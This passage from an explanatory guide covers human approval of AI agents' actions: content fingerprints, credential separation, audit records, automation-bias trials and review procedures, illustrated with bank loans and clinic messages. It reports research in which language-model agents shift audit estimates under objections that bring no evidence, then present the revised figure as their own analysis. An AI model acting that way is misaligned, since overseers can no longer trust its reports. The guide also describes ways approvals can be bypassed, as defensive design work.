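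A fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, prevents this. It is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one digit of the file gives a different string. The gate stores the fingerprint of what the officer saw and computes a new one just before release. If the offer has changed from £120,000 to £125,000, the strings differ and the case goes back for review.

The fingerprint has to cover the contents of the documents as well as their names. A paused run in OpenAI's toolkit keeps the pending tool call with its parameters, and approving the run releases that call. But if the call sends a file named "offer.pdf", the parameters stay the same when someone replaces the file. The fingerprint should also cover the evidence packet and the version of the lending policy. It should leave out details that change whenever the software generates the page, such as the time,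 because otherwise it will never match and every case will return to the officer.

A fingerprint can't detect changes in the outside world. LangChain tells developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before acting. Suppose an officer has cut the bakery's loan to £100,000, which gives a ratio of about 1.28, and the owner then takes out a van loan with repayments of £3,000 a year. The offer letter is the same, but the ratio is now about 1.14, below the bank's minimum of 1.25. The release component should fetch the credit file again and recompute the ratio. The bank must decide beforehand which changes are material, because a £40 movement in an account balance shouldn't send the case back to the officer.

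An edit creates new content that the old approval doesn't cover. For firms that run approvals in a separate system, LangChain advises starting a new job for a changed request instead of overwriting the original when the workflow resumes. In the pseudocode, an edited loan goes to a second officer because the first is now its preparer. A clinic would probably let a physician sign her own corrections, since she could have written the whole message herself. Even then, the gate should show her the final text and take a new fingerprint of it.

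Standing approvals undermine the pause by letting later actions proceed without review. OpenAI's toolkit, for example, lets a person approve every further call to the same tool for the rest of a run. AWS recommends limiting any such permission to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and either excluding higher-risk operations or requiring regular reconfirmation. Loan offers should be excluded because each has its own borrower and amount.

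European payment law already applies content-bound approval to ordinary customers. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments that need strong authentication. The customer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. For example, a code for a £900 payment to a builder can't authorise a £9,000 payment, or a £900 payment to someone else.

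This is a good precedent because it shows that approval of exact content can work for routine, high-volume payments. A loan requires a broader approval, though, because the code covers only the amount and the payee, not the reasons for paying. A customer persuaded to pay by a fraudster will still produce a valid code.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

These checks are of little use if the agent can send the offer itself. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how this problem arose in software development. The person who approved a change used to hold the login needed to make it, so approving the change and making it happened together. Now an agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere.

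The remedy is to give the credential only to the release component. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest three methods, which a deployer can combine. The software can issue a short-lived token for one particular action, network rules can keep the agent from reaching the payment system directly, or a sandbox can leave the agent with a single function for requesting release.

Models are also poorly suited to deciding which cases go to the gate. In the Quarkus tutorial, one agent estimates the car's value and another is instructed to seek approval if it is above $15,000. If the first agent values an $18,000 car at $14,000, the manager never sees the case. AWS recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision on which requests need approval, because text that a model reads while handling a request could influence how it classifies the risk.

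### What the frameworks provide

The main frameworks all offer a way to pause, but they differ in what happens when the agent resumes and in how much the developer has to add. *Class AgenticSystemSuspendedException* describes how LangChain4j, the Java library behind the Quarkus tutorial, can save the system's state and free the computer's resources while waiting for a person to respond, so developers don't have to copy the tutorial's five-minute wait.

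| Framework | How it pauses | How it resumes | What the developer adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain's LangGraph | A step calls a function that saves the state and waits indefinitely | The answer goes to the same saved run, and the step starts again from its beginning | A deadline, steps that can safely repeat, and a fresh check of outside facts |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | A tool that needs approval halts the run, which returns its state and the pending calls | The developer passes the state back with the decisions, and the run continues where it stopped | Storage for the state and handling of version changes |
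| Cloudflare's Workflows | A function called waitForApproval holds the job, with an optional time limit | Approval continues the job, and rejection raises an error | The response to a time-out, reminders and the audit table |
| LangChain4j | A step that needs a person suspends the system and saves its state | The developer supplies the answer and calls the agent again with the same ID | A service that collects the answers, and a way to list waiting cases after a crash |

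In OpenAI's toolkit, approval applies to tool calls. If an agent returns its finished report as text, it doesn't pause for approval, and the deployer's own code determines what happens to the report. A deployer that wants to approve final results should therefore have the agent send them through a tool that requires approval.

The LangChain, OpenAI and Cloudflare guides explain pausing and resuming in detail, but largely leave fingerprints and credential separation to the deployer. Pausing is becoming easier. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) reports that the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent wait for approval without keeping a server connection open.

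### Guarded Commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine most of these checks in one design. Every approval becomes an entry in a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A component called an adapter holds the credential, and it carries out an action only if four conditions hold:

1. The job went through the kind of approval that its path requires. If a large loan needs a senior officer, a junior officer's approval doesn't count.
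2. The approver decided under the same policy version, and with the same ledger history, that the software fixed when the transaction began.
3. The result about to go out has the fingerprint recorded in the approval. For an edit, the entry holds fingerprints of the original, the change and the edited version.
4. If the software reuses an old approval or applies an automatic rule, that shortcut passes checks of its own.

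If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. None of the systems the researchers compared enforces all four conditions by default. These systems include GitHub's controls on code changes and the permission prompts in the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor, but not the four frameworks in the table above.

Under the third condition, the person who edits a result also approves it. The design has one decision-maker per gate and leaves approval by several people to later work, so a bank with a maker-checker rule would have to extend it.

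The fourth condition includes a test of whether an old approval still fits new evidence. The policy version must be the same, and the original approver's authority must still be valid. The evidence must also match exactly after the software removes differences that the policy treats as irrelevant, such as line endings in a file. If all three requirements are met, the ledger gets a new entry that points back to the original decision. For example, if the workflow had to prepare the bakery's offer again from the same documents, the earlier approval could cover the new attempt, but one new bank statement in the file would send the case back to an officer.

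The researchers evaluated the design on 271,035 records of past work: 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 machine translations of Wikipedia text and 1,447 records of people using writing suggestions. They counted how many reviews reusing old decisions would have avoided and how often the reused decision differed from the person's actual decision. The last column of the table is the third column divided by the second.

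| Type of work | Reviews avoided | Different decisions, as a share of all cases | Different decisions, as a share of avoided reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% | about 4% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | about 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | about 38% |

Reuse saved almost no work on code changes, and in the other two cases the reused decision often differed from the person's. A different decision isn't necessarily wrong, since two editors may improve the same sentence in different ways. The matching also left out some of what the reviewers saw. For translations, it compared the source text, the languages and the policy version, but not the machine's draft. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that reuse is safe only if the match covers everything relevant to the decision or another check covers the rest.

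Automatic rules had mixed results. Letting through code changes that affected only documentation raised the share of avoided reviews to 8.5%, and only about 1% of those decisions differed. A rule that skipped review of short, supposedly low-risk translations avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but about 63% of those decisions differed. The researchers could trace the extra disagreement to that rule because the ledger records the basis for every decision. A bank that relaxed a trigger and then saw errors rise could use the same kind of record to look for the cause.

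Few loan files are identical, so they are probably more like code changes than writing suggestions. Reuse would therefore probably save a bank's officers little time, and the design's main benefit would be the checks before release.

The evidence for those checks is still limited. The software judged all 999 artificial plans correctly, including those with a missing or misplaced approval, and all 252,386 stored results matched their fingerprints. These tests checked the program's logic, but the researchers didn't test whether the adapter is secure or compare the design with an approval system in use. None of the data came from finance or medicine. The past records also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so that check ran only on made-up credentials.

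The design also doesn't check whether an approval was correct. If the officer overlooks the flood payout, all four conditions still hold and the offer goes out.

### What to record

Cloudflare's sample audit table stores the case, the decision to approve or reject, who made it, when, and an optional reason. An auditor could learn from this that an officer approved the bakery's loan on Friday, but not how much the loan was for or what evidence the officer relied on. AWS also recommends recording the time of the notification, the operation under review and any escalation. Bindschaedler and colleagues add the evidence exactly as the approver saw it, the approver's credentials and the policy version.

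The agent's own activity belongs in the record too. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose recording the agent's objectives, permissions and configuration at the start, then its tool use and intermediate outputs. They illustrate the framework with an email agent but haven't evaluated it. These are still sensible things to record, because without the second agent's output, for example, nobody could tell at which step the payout became income.

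The table combines these recommendations with the checks in the pseudocode. The entries for the bakery are invented.

| Field | Entry for the bakery's loan |
| --- | --- |
| Case and request | Loan 4711, second request, following an edit |
| Exact proposal and fingerprint | Offer of £100,000 over five years, with the full letter |
| Agent's configuration and activity | Versions of the models, instructions and tools, and each agent's output |
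| Evidence packet as displayed | Accounts, statements, a note on the flood payout, and the version of the screen |
| Trigger and policy version | Total lending above £50,000, under the March lending policy |
| Approver's identity and authority | Second officer's login, with a limit of £150,000 |
| Times | Notification on Friday at 15:10, answer at 16:05, expiry on Monday at 15:10 |
| Answer, reason and edits | First officer cut the loan from £120,000 to exclude the payout, and the second approved |
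| Reminders and escalations | None |
| Checks at release | Fingerprint matched, and the new credit file showed no further debt |
| Outcome | One offer sent, with the mail system's reference number |

The approver's identity should come from the login. Cloudflare's sample screen sends the fixed name "admin" with every approval, and the Quarkus tutorial fills in "Workshop User" if the request contains no name. A deployer that left these placeholders in place couldn't show who had approved anything. The outcome needs its own field because an approved offer may not have gone out. In Cloudflare's sample, the software records the approval before it signals the workflow to continue, so a failure between the two steps would leave a loan approved but the offer unsent.

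Cloudflare describes its audit table as immutable, but the sample code creates an ordinary database table, so the deployer has to prevent later changes. The audit record should also be separate from the framework's working data. Cloudflare's *Run Workflows* warns that the internal table of workflows can grow without limit and suggests, among other remedies, deleting finished cases after seven days. A bank may need the bakery's record for years, especially if it must reconstruct the decision after a default.

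Saved state can also contain sensitive data. OpenAI advises developers to treat the application data in a paused run as stored data and to keep secrets out of it. In a clinic, that state may include the patient's whole conversation, so it needs the same protection as their medical record.

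## Arranging the review so that the approver can catch errors

An approval gate can ensure that the bakery gets exactly the offer the officer approved, but it can't make him notice the insurance payout. Whether he notices depends on what he sees, in what order, and how long he has to look. Researchers have tested some of these factors, mostly with doctors.

### What the end of a chain hides

Suppose a chain has five steps, each right 98% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chain is right 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of the time. Nearly one draft in ten would be wrong, even though each step looks good when tested alone.

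The approver sees one fluent document instead of five steps. In about 79% of the wrong drafts, the last step made no error of its own but worked from an earlier step's mistake. An officer who only checks whether the recommendation follows from the figures beside it would find no fault in those drafts. In the bakery's draft, £46,000 does cover repayments of £29,000 about 1.6 times, so the officer has to ask where the £46,000 came from.

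The 90% figure is only a rough guide, because errors are rarely independent. One badly scanned bank statement may cause errors in several steps, so the errors are concentrated in fewer drafts. The agent may also detect an earlier mistake at a later step.

One remedy is to check the agent's steps as well as its result. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat et al., 2026) describes a program that does this for diagnoses. It finds clinical guidelines relevant to the agent's diagnosis and uses a language model to score whether each step fits them, with a score s between 0 and 1. The program converts each score to log(s/(1−s)), which is positive for a step that fits and negative for one that doesn't, and adds up the results, giving early steps less weight. A statistical model fitted to past cases with known answers then turns the total into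 a probability that the diagnosis is right.

In the paper's example, a patient has acute diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The physical examination doesn't match the guidelines on tenderness and fever, so the probability drops to 0.5. Blood tests and a CT scan then raise it again. On hospital records covering three diseases, the program rated a right diagnosis higher than a wrong one about 94% of the time. When the language model judged the steps without guidelines, its scores didn't reliably separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. This suggests that checking an agent's work against written rules is more useful than asking a second model whether the work looks sound.

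The method could fail in the case of the man with chest pain. The program looks up guidelines for the diagnosis the agent reached, and compares rival diagnoses only when it is uncertain. If it read only the agent's note, which doesn't mention the stairs, every step might fit the guidelines for reflux. Any such check should therefore read the original conversation.

### What to put in the evidence packet

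An evidence packet should let the approver open the source of any important statement in one click, and it should include any evidence against the proposal. The table shows invented packets for the two cases.

| Item | Bakery's loan | Clinic's message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim | Regular cash of £46,000 a year covers repayments of £29,000 | The tightness is probably acid reflux |
| Links to source passages | The lines of the bank statements that make up the £46,000 | The man's own words about the burning feeling |
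| Conflicting evidence | £15,000 came from an insurer in a single payment | The tightness comes on when he carries shopping upstairs |
| Rejected alternatives | Leaving out the payment, which gives a ratio of 1.07 | Angina, with the agent's reason for setting it aside |
| Missing data | No accounts for the months since the flood | No heart tracing, blood pressure or family history |
| Checks already run | A separate income calculation came out £15,000 lower | A search for pain on exertion found one passage |

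As with approval triggers, the row on conflicting evidence shouldn't depend only on the agent's own doubts. A separate program or a different model should check the raw documents for conflicts. The packet should also give the result of each check and list what nobody checked, since "all checks passed" mostly encourages the officer to approve.

The approver also needs information that the AI didn't have. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, none of which the AI used. The history improved the diagnoses, but the AI's predictions made no difference on average, even though they were more accurate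 than 78% of the radiologists. For the bakery, the equivalent might be a note from the branch manager who visited after the flood.

### Why approvers pass errors

Experiments can easily produce *automation bias*, even in people who have been warned about it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

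Physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

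An older study of mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

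| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A bank or clinic can't solve the problem just by appointing senior approvers, since even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Readers' scores may understate how often they caught the error, because a reader could reject the suggested rating and choose another wrong one.

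Both experiments included far more errors than a good agent would make: half of the cases in the first and 30% of the later mammograms in the second. If 4% of drafts are wrong, a physician who reviews 70 a day sees about three errors a day. At 0.4%, she sees one every three or four days. Neither experiment tested someone who had approved hundreds of correct drafts before seeing a wrong one. Dratsch and colleagues needed only ten correct suggestions to build trust, and a physician using a reliable agent would see that many by mid-morning. The catch rate for rare errors could therefore be lower than in these experiments. A deployer can find out only by planting errors in its own queue.

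Some evidence also suggests that deference isn't widespread. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where some physicians received a chatbot's assessment beforehand. A classifier did little better than chance at telling their notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The physicians evidently didn't copy the chatbot's work wholesale, but similar notes don't show that they caught its errors. They also saw the patients themselves, while the clinic's approver has only text.

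In the X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight on average. The predictions helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. This is compatible with the mammography results, because radiologists can give the AI too little weight on average and still defer strongly to it in the few cases where it is wrong. A single recommended rating may also influence people more than a set of probabilities.

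The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own. If a shadow on an X-ray looks like pneumonia to both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement adds little, because they are looking at the same shadow. A loan officer makes the same mistake if he reads the agent's summary of the bakery's accounts, finds the business healthy, and takes the agent's recommendation as confirmation.

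### What explanations improve

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis in a study of 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

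The last column of the table gives the share of wrong AI diagnoses that the radiologists followed. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one.

| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25.0% and 30.6% |
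| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points, not significant | 63.3% and 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses, no better than those who saw little or no explanation. They also followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses with a faulty explanation, slightly more than the 90.8% with a sound one. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, faulty explanations should have made them more hesitant.

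Part of the 12.2-point gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But among cases where the AI did equally well in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. An explanation may therefore help an approver accept good drafts, but there is little evidence that it helps them reject bad ones.

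The problem with the ranked list may also affect the evidence packet, since the packet includes rejected alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so physicians stop thinking of others. A packet could reduce this risk by showing only one or two serious alternatives, with the evidence for each and a test that would settle the matter. The approver could also write down an alternative of her own first. The study did not test either idea.

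There is better evidence for a rating that comes from outside the agent. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up to the Pakistani trial. The follow-up tested 72 physicians with AI training, and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations again contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families each scored the case, and the physicians saw the average.

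The group that saw both the general accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the design doesn't separate the effects of the two. A clinic would also need to know how often physicians reject a good draft because of a false red light, and how they respond to a false green one.

### Combining the work or dividing it

A person working with an AI's draft often doesn't make better decisions than either would alone, although final-decision approval is based on the assumption that they do. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, an insignificant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage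 points higher than the physicians without it.

Agarwal and two co-authors have worked out when it is better to divide cases between people and AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of people who judge correctly after seeing x. If x is well calibrated, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1−x, whichever is larger. Automating a case is more accurate whenever

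V(x) < max(x, 1−x)

For example, if the AI is 95% sure that a statement is true and people shown that figure are right 90% of the time, the person makes the result worse (both percentages are invented). When the AI was confident, the participants were indeed less accurate than it was, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They also made less effort on those cases, but this did little harm.

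The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones with the AI's assessment, but within the margin of error, it did no better than leaving the assessment out. The X-ray experiment led to a similar conclusion, that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that a fixed rule for combining calibrated predictions, such as a person's and an AI's, into one yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Better combinations are possible when more is known about how the parties' information is related. The theorem also allows for one party deciding and the other correcting only obvious errors. That is close to an approver's job, but high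 confidence that the AI is wrong isn't enough to guarantee that overriding it will avoid this loss of accuracy.

These findings are an argument against having a person approve everything, and that argument may get stronger as models improve. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best policy still sent a substantial share of statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. However, their participants were untrained and had no special knowledge of the statements. Physicians and loan officers often know things that aren't in the file, and the X-ray experiment showed that such information can be valuable. An organisation may also want a person to decide for reasons other than accuracy.

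When a person must make every decision, the fact-checking results support showing them the AI's assessment, because people who saw it did significantly better than people who didn't. Replacing the exact probability with three levels, like a traffic light, gave nearly the same accuracy, so the review packet can stay simple.

A deployer can also divide the work within a case. The agent can add up five years of bank statements, while the officer decides whether the bakery's customers will come back after the flood. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested building AI tools that focus on information people aren't already using. An agent built this way might point out an odd payment on page 31 instead of summarising what the officer will read anyway.

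### Judging before or after seeing the draft

If the officer works out the bakery's regular income before he opens the draft, he gets £31,000 and has to explain why the draft's figure is £46,000. If he opens the draft first and looks for faults, he may go through the statements only to confirm the £46,000.

There is little direct evidence on the effect of the order. In one part of the X-ray experiment, radiologists assessed each patient without AI before assessing the same patient with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses, but they were checking their method, not comparing ways to approve an agent's finished draft.

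Judging first may also have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which computer suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians' first hypothesis, but hardly helped if they came later. A physician who has already made up her mind may ignore a correct draft. She is presumably also less likely to accept a wrong one, so judging first should be most useful where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong rejection.

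Alternatively, a formula could combine the person's judgment with the AI's. In the fact-checking experiment, at least 7.7% of people's wrong answers came from combining the two badly, and a good formula would have avoided those. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that people might exaggerate their answers to influence the result. The formula would also make the final decision, which defeats the purpose of having an approver.

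A sensible compromise is to ask the approver for one or two answers, instead of a full assessment, before showing the agent's answer. The officer could enter the regular income, and the physician could enter the likeliest diagnosis and the most dangerous one she can't yet rule out. This takes a minute or two and leaves a record of what the approver initially thought. That record may be useful even if answering first makes no difference to accuracy, for instance if a jury later has to decide whether the physician really reviewed the case.

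### The time budget

Suppose a physician at the clinic needs six minutes to review a draft properly, so she can review 70 in a seven-hour day. If the agent produces 200, she has 2.1 minutes for each. A step-by-step explanation as long as those Spitzer and colleagues used, about 190 words, would take more than a third of that time to read at 240 words a minute, leaving her about 80 seconds for the conversation, the packet and the decision.

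Even six minutes may be too short for difficult cases. The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues averaged 519 seconds a case with the language model and 565 without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. At the pace they kept with the model, a physician could finish 48 cases in a seven-hour day. Those physicians had to write out their reasoning, which probably takes longer than approving a draft. But they were only 46 seconds faster with the model, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so a clinic shouldn't assume that a good draft makes careful review much faster.

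The time budget is an average, so the physician can give some cases more time than others. If 50 simple cases take three minutes each, she has 13.5 minutes for each of the other 20. The budget also assumes that she reads for seven hours without a break, so 70 cases is the maximum.

Reviewing 200 drafts at six minutes each takes 20 hours, which is a day's work for three physicians. Fewer physicians would have to read less carefully to get through the queue. The software should therefore limit how many cases it gives one approver in a day and pass the rest to someone else.

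A minimum time on each screen is a weaker safeguard, because a physician can leave the screen open while she does something else. Review times are still worth recording, because they can reveal that she approved drafts too quickly to have read them, such as 40 in 20 minutes.

### Agents that give way to the approver

An approver who disagrees with a draft can send it back, but the agent may then adopt the approver's opinion. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested this with language models playing a senior associate at an audit firm. Each model estimated how much a manufacturer should set aside for a cost such as unpaid customer bills. In one case, the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 and the audit team expected about $1.95 million. The model then received a message that said someone considered the estimate too high or too low but gave no new evidence.

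Wang sent 9,050 follow-up messages across twelve combinations of model and reasoning level. For comparison, some messages only asked the model to confirm its answer. An objection from the engagement partner, who leads the audit, moved the average estimate significantly more than this neutral request did in nine of the twelve combinations.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra's answers hardly moved. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers moved by an extra 24% of the gap between the client's figure and the team's, and those of Google's Gemma 4, with reasoning switched on, moved by an extra 67%. For the unpaid bills, 24% of the gap is about $265,000.

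The direction of the change also depended on the model. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 gave way almost only when the partner wanted a more cautious estimate, while Sonnet, Gemma and some others gave way in both directions. A loan officer who keeps asking whether the income estimate is too high could therefore push a cautious agent into recommending against a loan to a financially sound bakery.

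The models were better at resisting people with an obvious interest in the answer. When the client's finance chief wanted a lower estimate, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never gave way. But an agent might well miss a less obvious interest and treat a loan officer as a neutral colleague, even though he has a sales target and benefits from a favourable answer.

Review is supposed to give a second opinion. Suppose the officer writes "your income figure looks low" and the agent finds a reason to raise it. The officer then approves a figure that came from him, though the record lists the agent as its preparer. In Wang's experiment, models that changed their estimates usually worked them out again from the case materials, and only a minority mentioned the person who had objected. An auditor reading the final explanation would think the agent and the officer had reached the same opinion independently.

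The experiment had one fictional client, a single objection each time and no correct answer, so it measured how much the models' answers changed, not whether they were right. The models had no tools, and no human auditors did the same task for comparison. The models did respond to evidence. When the client's explanation came with supporting documents, they moved significantly towards the client's figure in nearly every setting. A deployer shouldn't try to make an agent refuse all changes, since the reviewer is sometimes right.

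Wang proposes telling the agent to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence rather than a reason to revise. This is easy to add, but Wang hasn't tested it. He also recommends logging every objection and repeating the pressure test whenever the model changes. Using a second agent as the reviewer may not help, because the two agents could defer to each other and appear to agree.

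### A six-minute review

The clinic could arrange its review as follows. The times are invented, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. The queue gives each physician at most 70 cases a day. A longer conversation counts as more than one case, because reading 1,500 words takes just over six minutes.
2. For the first two minutes, the physician sees the patient's record and his own messages, but not the agent's note or draft. She enters the likeliest diagnosis and the most dangerous one she can't yet rule out.
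3. The draft and the evidence packet then open beside her answers. For two minutes, she follows up any difference by opening the source passages. Even if there is no difference, she compares the agent's note with the patient's words, since a mistake there would carry through to the draft.
4. She spends a minute on the missing data and the results of the outside checks, including the rating from other models. These come after her own answers so that a green light can't take their place.
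5. In the last minute, she approves, edits, rejects or sends back the draft. If she sends it back, she must attach evidence or ask a question, such as "What explains the tightness on the stairs?" The next version highlights every change and the agent's reason for it.
6. Besides the usual audit record, the gate stores her first answers, earlier versions of the draft and everything she wrote to the agent.

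The physician reviewing the case of the man with chest pain would read about the stairs before she saw the word "reflux", and would probably enter angina as the diagnosis she couldn't rule out. The draft would then have to justify ruling out angina, which it can't do.

The bank can follow the same order in its fifteen-minute reviews by having the officer enter the bakery's regular income before the draft opens. If he sends the draft back and the agent merely adopts his view, a second officer should approve the new version, as with an edit.

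## Approving reports, loans and payments in finance

UK financial firms mostly use agents to prepare decisions that people then make. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October, covers 196 firms. Of the 105 that answered the full set of questions, including those about agents, 80% had deployed agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down how much freedom the agents have.

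| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm may use several kinds of agent. Nearly half the firms have agents that act within fixed rules, presumably without a person approving each action, so agents probably act without such approval at more than 2% of firms. The survey counts firms rather than decisions, so a bank whose only agent tidies spreadsheets counts as much as one whose agents prepare half its loans.

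Firms are much more cautious about decisions that move money or affect customers directly. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. For automated messages to customers, 16% already used agents, and 34% did or planned to. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

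Survey findings can differ widely depending on what counts as autonomy. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. If "autonomy" includes acting within fixed rules, the two surveys may disagree less than they appear to.

Approving an agent before deployment is also different from approving its decisions. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that human approval and review before deployment were common, but monitoring afterwards was much less common. According to DIGIT, only about half of the firms used ongoing monitoring, and only about half used periodic review. A bank that approved its lending chain before deployment and hasn't checked it since could therefore report human approval, even though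 no officer looks at the loans.

Some firms doubt that case-by-case approval can last. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) notes that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and reports that several participants from regulated firms wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Similarly, HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls to match an agent's permissions and potential impact, without a person having to approve every output. This approach is close to the Financial Stability Board's risk-based triggers, and still allows for human approval where an error would be costly.

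### An investment research report

In the United States, a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for clients or for itself) can't send a research report to ordinary investors until a qualified supervisor has approved it. This rule, *2210. Communications with the Public*, comes from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. It requires a registered principal (a manager with supervisory duties) to approve each "retail communication" before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A retail communication is written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days.

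The rule covers research on both shares and bonds, according to an older rule notice that vLex reproduces. However, reports that go only to institutional investors, such as insurance companies, don't need approval before use. A firm could therefore use the same agent to write two similar reports and need a principal to approve only one of them before use.

The qualifications an approver needs depend on what they check. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* requires anyone who approves the content of research on shares to register as a research principal or a supervisory analyst. A general securities principal may check the required disclosures, such as conflicts of interest, but that registration alone doesn't allow them to approve the analysis. The analyst who prepares the report must also register and normally pass an exam, according to FINRA's *Research Analyst Rules*, though there is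 no equivalent rule for bond analysts. If an agent does most of the analyst's work, the supervisor may be the only qualified person who examines the argument closely.

Suppose an agent drafts a report on a shipping company with a profit of $300 million. It divides the profit by 100 million shares to get $3 a share, then multiplies by 15 to set a price target of $45. But its share count is out of date. The company has issued 50 million new shares, so the profit is only $2 a share and the target should be $30. A supervisor who checks only the multiplication will miss the error. The supervisor's registration shows that he or she knows how to value a company, but it doesn't show that he or she looked up the number of shares.

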